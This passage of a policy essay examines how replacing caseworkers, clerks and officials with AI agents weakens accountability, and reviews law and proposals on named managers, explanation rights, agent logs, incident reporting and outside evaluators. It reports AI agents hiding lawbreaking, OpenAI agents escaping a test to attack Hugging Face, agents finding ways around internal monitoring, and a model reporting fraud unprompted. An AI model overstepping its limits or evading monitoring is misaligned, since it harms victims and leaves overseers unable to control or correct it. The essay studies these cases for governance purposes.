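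Showing that lost answerability weakens human influence therefore takes a further argument. Suppose a benefits agency replaces its caseworkers with AI agents. Nobody is left who might refuse an order, talk to a reporter or take pity on a recipient. Complaints go to an inbox that no one with authority reads, so the agency's leaders stop learning about harm to recipients. Voters who hear of it cannot tell whom to press for change.

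Any part of this might not happen. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone does not show that people have lost power, since they may keep the right to make decisions, replace the system or revise the arrangement. They ask for a separate argument for each step between an AI system taking over some authority and people permanently losing it.

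### Officials who refuse

The best-supported step concerns staff. An elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs the army, the police and the civil service to cooperate, and O'Keefe and colleagues note that the people in them may refuse. American soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, and civil servants have a right to refuse them, although the limits of that right are unclear. Replacing these people with AI agents that followed their principal's orders even when the orders were unlawful would remove this safeguard.

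Such agents would also make poor witnesses. A human accomplice may testify in return for a lighter sentence, but an agent has no sentence to reduce, and its principal may be able to erase its memory. O'Keefe and colleagues add that an agent might hide its lawbreaking even from its principal, who could then truthfully deny knowing about it. They propose requiring agents in government to follow the law.

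In one of their examples, a prisoner is rude to a guard, and the warden retaliates by forging a doctor's note that stops the prisoner's medicine. Going without it permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden, and the state will probably pay. But if an AI agent runs the prison and forges the note, the prisoner cannot sue the agent, the staff who believed the note have a good defense, and the state may be immune.

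Two officials in Richard Nixon's administration refused to use the tax service against his political opponents. In September 1972 the White House counsel, John Dean, gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the Internal Revenue Service, a list of several hundred supporters and staff of Nixon's election opponent and asked him to investigate their taxes. Walters took the list to the treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing with it. Walters locked it in a safe and gave it to a congressional committee the next year. The attempt to misuse the tax service later became part of the case for impeaching Nixon.

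Walters refused the order and kept the evidence. An AI agent that selected tax returns for audit could have worked through Dean's list in minutes. It might also have kept a perfect log, but somebody would still have had to give that log to Congress.

Refusal can matter even more when a government is about to use force. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who had detained President Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to storm the Russian parliament building. Officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

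These cases do not show that officials usually refuse. From 1969 to 1973, a special staff inside the same tax service collected files on more than 11,000 people and organizations, many of them chosen for their politics. People have carried out far worse orders. An unlawful order given to human staff has some chance of failing, which depends on who they are, what they risk by refusing and whether anyone will support them.

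The number of people who know about misconduct also affects whether it is exposed. Suppose an insurer has 300 claims clerks who all know that it refuses valid claims to stay within budget, and each has a 1% chance of telling a regulator or reporter this year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%. If agents replace the clerks and only ten employees know, the chance falls to about 10%. Real employees influence one another, and the ten who remain may know more than a clerk would and have more to lose. But a practice that takes 300 people is generally much harder to keep secret than one that takes ten.

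Agents might refuse as well. Some of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face objected to it, and in tests Anthropic published in 2025, its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes tried to report apparent fraud to the authorities. But the deployer can weaken this safeguard, because it chooses the model, writes its instructions and decides whether it can send email. A manager can also dismiss a clerk who refuses, but must then find a willing replacement and hope the first clerk keeps quiet.

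### Complaints that nobody with authority reads

Replacing staff with agents does not by itself cut off complaints, and human organizations can ignore them too. In early 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who worked on Robodebt, warned senior officials that the department was in effect stealing from the people it served. The scheme continued for more than two years afterward. Taylor eventually made a difference by giving evidence to the Royal Commission, but long after most of the harm had been done.

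Agents could even give people more influence over organizations. Senior people at most large organizations don't have time to read every complaint. An agent can read them all and report that 60 patients have complained about refused infusions since October. Patients can also use agents to write appeals, which should help those who are too ill or too poor to fight a refusal themselves. Kulveit and colleagues list AI delegates that argue for people's interests among their possible remedies. But if writing a complaint takes almost no effort, organizations will receive far more of them and may take each one less seriously. The insurer could have its own agent reply to patients' agents, and they might exchange thousands of messages without the claims director hearing about any of them.

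Agents also make an accountability sink cheaper to run. A call center with no power to change anything still has to pay people to listen to angry callers, and some of those workers quit. An agent can keep apologizing to callers without drawing a wage or quitting.

Leaders can also stop learning about harm when somebody changes what gets measured. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* (2026), a forum essay, gives an example from American schools. Thomas Kane, a Harvard professor of education, says pupils' progress began to decline after policymakers "switched off the early warning system" of holding schools to account for test results. The timing is weak evidence that the change caused the decline, because much else happened in those years. But it is a reasonable example of how officials can lose sight of a problem even though every school still has human teachers and a principal.

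The danger with agents is that they report only what someone asks for. A clerk who keeps hearing from frightened patients may mention it, unprompted, at lunch to a colleague who knows the claims director. But a director who wanted to know could easily ask the agent, so this step in the argument depends mostly on whether directors still benefit from not knowing.

### Pressure without a person to blame

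The argument's last step, that voters and customers lose a target for their anger, is the least convincing. Voters can vote against a government that used a system without knowing which official approved it. A legislature can cut an agency's budget without identifying who wrote the AI agent's instructions, shareholders can replace a board, and customers can leave. In the Robodebt case, it took a change of government to make former ministers explain themselves under oath, so influence can also produce answerability.

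These pressures work badly when the group harmed is small or the harm is hidden. An insurer's customers cannot compare its refusal letters with a rival's, and many get their insurance through an employer anyway. Shareholders who profit from wrongful refusals have little reason to object. A person whose disability benefit has stopped cannot wait for the next election. People like this benefit most from being able to reach an official who must answer, because they have so little other influence.

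Elected governments have restrained powerful companies before, by breaking up monopolies and shortening the working day. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) is therefore too pessimistic in calling it "simply delusional" to expect existing democratic institutions to keep technology companies and their AI in check. It argues that free elections have long coexisted with great inequalities of wealth and influence. In response to the objection that their proposed A-corps would speed up disempowerment, Arbel and colleagues accept that the safeguards against some kinds of it will have to be political.

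Others question how much influence people have to lose. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* disputes Kulveit and colleagues' starting assumption that today's institutions are "fairly aligned" with what people want. It cites Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's study of 1,779 American policy questions between 1981 and 2002, which found that majorities of citizens generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organized interests. But other political scientists reexamined the same data and found that middle-income and rich Americans wanted the same thing on about 90% of the questions. Where they disagreed, the rich got their way only slightly more than half the time.

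If ordinary people already had very little influence, they would lose less than Kulveit and colleagues fear when agents replaced officials. The essay's gloomier conclusion is that institutions which already fail to correct known problems will be worse at noticing and stopping the spread of AI. Both could be true. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), Subramanyam Sahoo adds that people who delegate decisions may lose the ability to contest them, even if they keep their votes and formal authority. By the time they wanted to overrule an agent, they might not know enough to do so.

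### Who would end up with the power

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that most people could lose influence, but probably not everyone. If AI does all the work and owns nothing, all income goes to the people who own the companies and computers. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than half and give people the money. The leaders of a few governments and companies would still hold formal power, and could ask a truthful AI system whether they were about to lose it. The essay therefore concludes that extreme concentration of power among a few people is much more likely than the disempowerment of all humans, as long as AI systems do what their owners want.

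In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's coauthors, replied to the point about ownership by saying that kings once owned nearly everything and had absolute power on paper, yet many became figureheads. In a vast machine economy, he argued, a small group of human owners who neither produced nor decided anything might find that nobody respected their property rights. He acknowledged that those rights might survive, partly because keeping humans alive would be cheap.

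This disagreement matters a great deal for humanity's survival but much less for the refused patient. If all the power goes to a few hundred executives and officials, one of them could in principle explain the insurer's budget but would not have to.

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* also objects that handing decisions to AI may be good for people. A trustworthy agent might decide benefit claims more fairly than a tired or prejudiced caseworker, and recipients might prefer a correct decision they could not question to a wrong one they could. The number of decisions AI makes is therefore, on its own, a poor measure of harm. But somebody has to find out whether the agent is trustworthy, and the people affected by its decisions are often the first to notice its mistakes.

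### Whether people would fight back

The most detailed criticism of gradual scenarios so far is Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026). Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that reinforces the loss of influence, and leave out people who notice what is happening and organize against it. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm laborers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win limits on AI. Jedlička also thinks a smooth, worldwide decline is unlikely because the European Union and China regulate AI more tightly than the United States does, and instead expects reversals and possibly violent conflict.

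The criticism is right that the paper says little about organized resistance. But Kulveit and colleagues do expect governments with advanced AI to predict and suppress unrest before it becomes a threat, and companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics. Jedlička's own examples are mixed. The machine-breakers had little lasting success. The Hollywood writers won protections, but they had bargaining power because studios still needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that kind of power.

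The two accounts may differ mainly about timing. Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before a sudden revolt, and Kulveit and colleagues believe that people can still intervene now. Kulveit and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to Jedlička. In an earlier post, *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit complained that even people who accept the economic argument tend to avoid its implications for states and culture, but Jedlička discusses both.

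Resistance also requires people to blame somebody. Jedlička remarks in a footnote that when companies lay off workers, whom the public holds responsible matters more than whether AI caused the layoffs. People can therefore put pressure on a company that has never explained itself, but they may also pick the wrong target. Patients who blamed AI in general for refused treatment might campaign to ban claims agents, and an insurer could then go back to human clerks and hold them to the same budget.

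### What researchers could measure

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, how much money those systems spend without supervision, and how complicated legislation becomes. Most of these would show how far AI had spread. They also propose measuring how well traditional democratic mechanisms affect outcomes, which is closer to measuring human influence, but they do not mention appeals or complaints.

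Reversal rates on appeal are the easiest measure to start with because some organizations already publish them. In 2023, private Medicare Advantage insurers in the United States fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of those refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the ones appealed, so appeals changed about 9.6% of all refusals.

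The reversal rate is misleading on its own. Suppose 20% of an insurer's refused patients appeal and half of them win, so appeals correct 10% of refusals. The insurer then puts an agent in charge of appeals and asks for more paperwork. Now only 5% appeal, mostly people with very strong cases, and 90% of them win. The reversal rate has risen from 50% to 90%, but appeals now correct only 4.5% of refusals. Finding out how many refusals were wrong would require independent doctors to review a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed.

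Researchers could also send the same test complaint to many agencies and record how long it takes to reach a person who could reverse the decision, and how long it takes to reach one who could change the agent's instructions. They would have to count the attempts that never got through, since averaging only the successful ones would make the worst agencies look better than they are.

Policy changes after complaints are harder to measure but are the most informative about influence. For each kind of mistake, a researcher could count how many people had successfully complained before the organization changed its practice, and then check whether the same complaint kept arriving. An insurer that loosened its budget after five successful appeals would be more responsive to its patients than one that needed 500. Without the second check, the researcher could mistake a reworded letter for a change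 in practice.

None of these figures would show that agents had caused a change unless researchers began collecting them before the caseworkers left. The best place to study this would be an agency that introduced agents in its regional offices at different times. If complaints began to lead to changes less often in the offices that had switched, but not in those still waiting, that would be good evidence that the agents had reduced people's influence. Researchers could make the same comparison for staff reports of wrongdoing, though a fall might mean either less wrongdoing or fewer staff left to report it.

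## Duties to explain, record and correct

Researchers can compare offices in this way only if the agency keeps records and lets outsiders see them. An agency with something to hide will probably do neither unless the law requires it to. Lawmakers can make a named manager answer for an agent, give affected people a right to an explanation or a human review, or require organizations to keep logs and report incidents. How much these duties help the patient whose infusions the insurer refused depends on who must disclose what happened, who receives the disclosure, and whether the recipient, such as a regulator, has the power to act on it.

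### A manager whose name is on file

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators struggled to punish senior bankers, who could say they had not known what people several levels below them were doing. The Senior Managers Regime is meant to remove that excuse. It began with banks in March 2016 and now covers insurers and most other financial firms. A regulator must approve each senior manager, and a written statement sets out that person's responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager for not taking the steps reasonably expected of someone in that job. Managers who delegate work must still oversee it.

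A British insurer would therefore have to tell its regulator which senior manager was responsible for claims. Blaming the agent would not help that manager much, because putting an agent in charge is a form of delegation. It might help to say that the firm had tested the agent and checked a sample of the claims it refused. The manager would have to explain this not to the patient but to the regulator, which can demand changes at the firm.

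Penalties have been rare. The two best-known fines in the regime's first seven years were for Jes Staley and Carlos Abarca. Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, was fined £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. Abarca's case is much closer to the insurer's. He was chief information officer of the bank TSB in 2018, when it moved its customers to a new computer system that failed and left many of them unable to use their accounts. The regulator found that he had relied on a supplier's assurance that it was ready without checking properly, and fined him £81,620 in 2023. TSB had already been fined £48.65 million, so naming a responsible manager did not protect the company from a penalty.

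The small number of fines could mean that managers have become more careful or that cases against them are hard to prove. Parliament at first required managers to show that they had acted reasonably, but it shifted the burden of proof to regulators before the rule took effect. When the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated the regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved individuals' behavior. Firms have a reason to tell their regulator that, and the survey did not measure whether customers were harmed less.

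Auditors face stricter duties. A named partner signs the audit report on a British company, and the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, holds the partner and the firm responsible for the audit whether or not they used AI. It sanctions partners fairly regularly. In 2023 it fined KPMG £21 million over its audits of the failed construction company Carillion, fined the lead partner £350,000 and excluded him from the profession for ten years. Holding partners responsible seems fair mainly because they can refuse to sign. But they also need to know whether the tools are any good, and in a 2025 review of the six largest firms, the council found that the firms were not formally measuring how automated tools affected audit quality.

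### Asking for an explanation or a human review

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives some rights directly to the affected person. When a company makes a serious decision about someone by automated means alone, for instance because a contract requires it, that person has the right to contest the decision, have a human review it, and ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

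The EU's Court of Justice explained what that means in February 2025, in a case where a phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the credit agency had actually used their personal data. A formula alone would not be enough. The agency might, for example, show how different data would have changed the result. If it claimed the details were trade secrets, it had to give them to a court or regulator, which would decide what the customer could see.

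If an insurer's agent became more likely to refuse as the budget ran out, an account that left out the budget would not describe how the agent reached its decision. The patient would therefore have a good argument for including it, though the insurer might object that its budget is not personal data about the patient. A ruling could take a long time.

The insurer might also have a nurse approve each refusal, so that the decision is no longer fully automated. The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even when a human made the final decision with the help of a high-risk AI system. Its list of high-risk uses includes deciding who qualifies for public benefits, and pricing and risk assessment in health insurance, but it does not mention a private insurer's decisions on claims. The recipient of a disability benefit would therefore have a clearer right to an explanation than the refused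 patient, who may have to rely on the GDPR. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for the listed high-risk uses to December 2, 2027, and the right to an explanation is probably of little use before then.

California goes further on human review. Since January 2025 it has required a doctor or another qualified professional, rather than software, to decide whether to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Such a professional would have had to decide on the patient's infusions before the letter went out, at least if the state regulated the plan.

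But a human decision can be very quick. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had picked out claims where the test did not match the diagnosis, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna said that the system sped up payment and that the patients had already received the care. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on people to catch software's mistakes and concluded that people mostly cannot do what those policies expect. Green would require agencies to show that human oversight works before they adopt a system.

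### Knowing whose agent it was

Victims can't use a right to an explanation if they don't know whom to ask, and Hugging Face didn't know for five days. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that today's technical standards can show that an agent exists and had permission to enter a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anybody had validly authorized it to act. They want a registry that links every agent to a person or company. They are promoting their own design for such a registry, but the gap they describe in the standards is real.

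The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a year to write standards for deploying agents securely, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*. The standards would cover tamper-proof logs and a continuously updated inventory of all the agents an organization runs. Federal civilian agencies would have to apply them, and the government would press companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them. They would be voluntary for most other organizations.

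Rep. Josh Gottheimer introduced the bill on September 9, according to his office's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), and it does not appear to have advanced since. If it passed, the disability agency would have an inventory and logs that a court or inspector could request. The insurer would still be free to ignore the standards, and the proposal does not seem to let a patient see a log.

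Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act covers agents that consumers use for things like online shopping. Their providers would have to register with the FTC, act in the user's interest and keep auditable records in real time. According to Biometric Update, users could get those records on request, and an agent could not pass its authority to another agent without the user's express permission. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill does not settle who bears the loss when an agent does something its user never authorized.

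Warner's bill would give a patient the records of an agent the patient had hired to write an appeal, but not those of the insurer's agent, which are the ones that matter. Warner introduced the bill on July 21, 2026, the day OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but he had released a draft three weeks earlier. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and there is no sign that the committee has voted on it.

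How long an organization must keep a log can matter as much as what it contains. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, deployers will generally have to keep logs for at least six months. If an insurer refuses a patient coverage in October, the patient might not find a lawyer until the following summer, and by then the insurer could lawfully have deleted the log. A safer rule would make the insurer keep the log for as long as the patient can sue.

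### Reporting incidents

Self-driving cars provide some evidence about mandatory reporting. American regulators have required companies to report certain crashes since 2021. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's reports left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and the company later paid a $1.5 million penalty to the federal safety regulator and $500,000 to resolve a criminal case over a false report. Its owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis in 2024.

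Cruise left out the worst part of what happened despite its duty to report. The duty made that omission an offense, and the regulator's power to take the cars off the road influenced the company far more than a $1.5 million fine would have.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power over AI. Large AI companies would have to be able to shut down their systems, and they would have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The department could demand documents and sworn testimony. It could order a company to slow or stop a system, and the company would then have to preserve the model and its activity data. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

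These powers are strong, but it is doubtful whether they would have applied to the attack that gave the bill its publicity. A reportable incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the department could argue that the exception ended when the agents escaped. OpenAI could reply that the attack was still part of "other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that OpenAI had not released the model, whereas the bill concerns systems that companies offer to others. The House draft is dated July 13, before anyone outside Hugging Face knew of the attack, which may explain why the bill fits it poorly.

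The bill would also exempt what companies submit from freedom of information requests. Congress would get a report only if the department ordered a company to act. Nobody would have to tell the victims anything. The bill would not cover the insurer at all, because it applies only to companies that offer a very expensive AI system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it.

Ted Lieu, one of the bill's two sponsors, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu's election as chair of the House Democratic caucus may help the bill next year, when he joins the leadership that sets the party's agenda.

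Nathaniel Moran, the other sponsor, had already introduced an incident reporting bill in June. Under that bill, developers of the most advanced models would report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department (Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*). Warner prefers voluntary reports, and his legislative agenda includes a separate bill with a system modeled on aviation's (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda*, 2026). The aviation system works well partly because American pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes can usually avoid a penalty. An AI company has less reason to volunteer a report that could lower its share price and help people sue it, unless it gets some protection in return.

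These bills are unlikely to pass soon. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in late September that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the election. The same day, Senator Ted Cruz blocked another Warner bill, on AI risk management, by objecting to a request to pass it without a vote, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026).

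### The FTC's subpoenas and the assessors inside the labs

The FTC used its existing powers to demand information from AI companies. Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* reports that on September 30, 2026, a senior official said the agency would demand information and executives' testimony from leading developers. In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

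Executives who have to testify must explain the company's actions themselves, not through an unsigned blog post. The FTC can also sue, and its settlements can require a company to change its practices for years. But it can act only on unfair or deceptive practices, and it normally keeps what it collects in an investigation confidential. If it closes the case without suing, the public may never learn what the executives said.

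A trial would be more public. Blycha and colleagues note that California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that it endangered the public by testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and made misleading statements about safety. OpenAI could still settle before anyone testifies in court.

Both companies have meanwhile given outside evaluators access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently,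 but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

Such access can uncover what a company's own statements leave out. Earlier in the autumn, researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring, and learned that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

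Redactions can also prevent readers from checking a reviewer's conclusions. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks from its models, it said that examples redacted from the public version had led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. The comparison overstates METR's power, because a bank cannot send its examiners home, and they work for an agency that can restrict its business. METR can publish criticism, which matters to a company that has just sold shares to the public, but it cannot stop an agent. The FTC also planned to demand information from METR itself. That could reveal findings that the companies would have redacted, but it might make other companies more reluctant to invite assessors.

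### When a named owner is only a scapegoat

One objection to naming a responsible person is that companies will name whoever is easiest to sacrifice. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, and a legal duty could make it worse by giving it official approval. Suppose the insurer makes a nurse the registered owner of its claims agent, and the nurse signs 400 refusals in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds.

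The objection is valid for the nurse, but it is a reason to choose the owner more carefully rather than to go without one. The owner must be able to stop the agent without first persuading someone more senior, and an owner who can only recommend a pause should not be blamed when the agent keeps running. OpenAI's new rule on its most severe alerts is a good model because stopping is the default.

Review time is easier to check because it can be calculated. If a careful review takes ten minutes, one nurse can do 48 in an eight-hour day, so 400 refusals a day need nine nurses. An insurer that employs only one nurse has decided not to review most of its refusals, and the person who made that decision should answer for it. The insurer could instead review a random sample carefully, as long as it does not pretend that a nurse has read every file.

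The owner also needs information that the agent's own reports will not supply, including complaints, any warnings from staff, and a regular sample of refusals that includes some nobody appealed. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarizes work by Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, who suggest that agents explain their plans before acting so that people can catch problems early. That would help, but a plan, like a refusal letter, can leave out the real reason for a refusal.

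Oversight rules most often fail to give the owner a say in the agent's goal. The AI Act will require deployers to give the people who oversee high-risk systems the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and those people must be able to stop the system. It does not require that they have any say in the system's goal. A nurse with plenty of time and the power to stop the system could still spend all day correcting refusals caused by a budget somebody else set.

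The insurer's claims director comes closest to meeting all of these conditions. If the finance chief set the budget over the director's objections, the finance chief should have to explain the budget, and the director should have to explain why the agent could refuse treatment without a doctor's review. Both need a way to record their objections. A director who asked in writing for nine nurses and got one has a good answer for a regulator, who then knows whom to question next.

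These conditions would make the job harder to fill. Some managers would refuse to take responsibility for an agent whose decisions they could not check, so the insurer might have to limit what the agent does, for example by letting it approve claims but not refuse them. That would cost money, but it is hard to see why the insurer should let an agent refuse treatment if no executive will answer for the refusals.

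Even a well-chosen owner will sometimes miss things. Under the British standard of reasonable steps, a manager who checked sensibly but was unlucky escapes punishment. That manager should still have to tell the patient what happened. The British regime also expects firms to brief new senior managers on the problems they are taking over, so a claims director who resigns in December should leave an explanation of the budget's effects in October.
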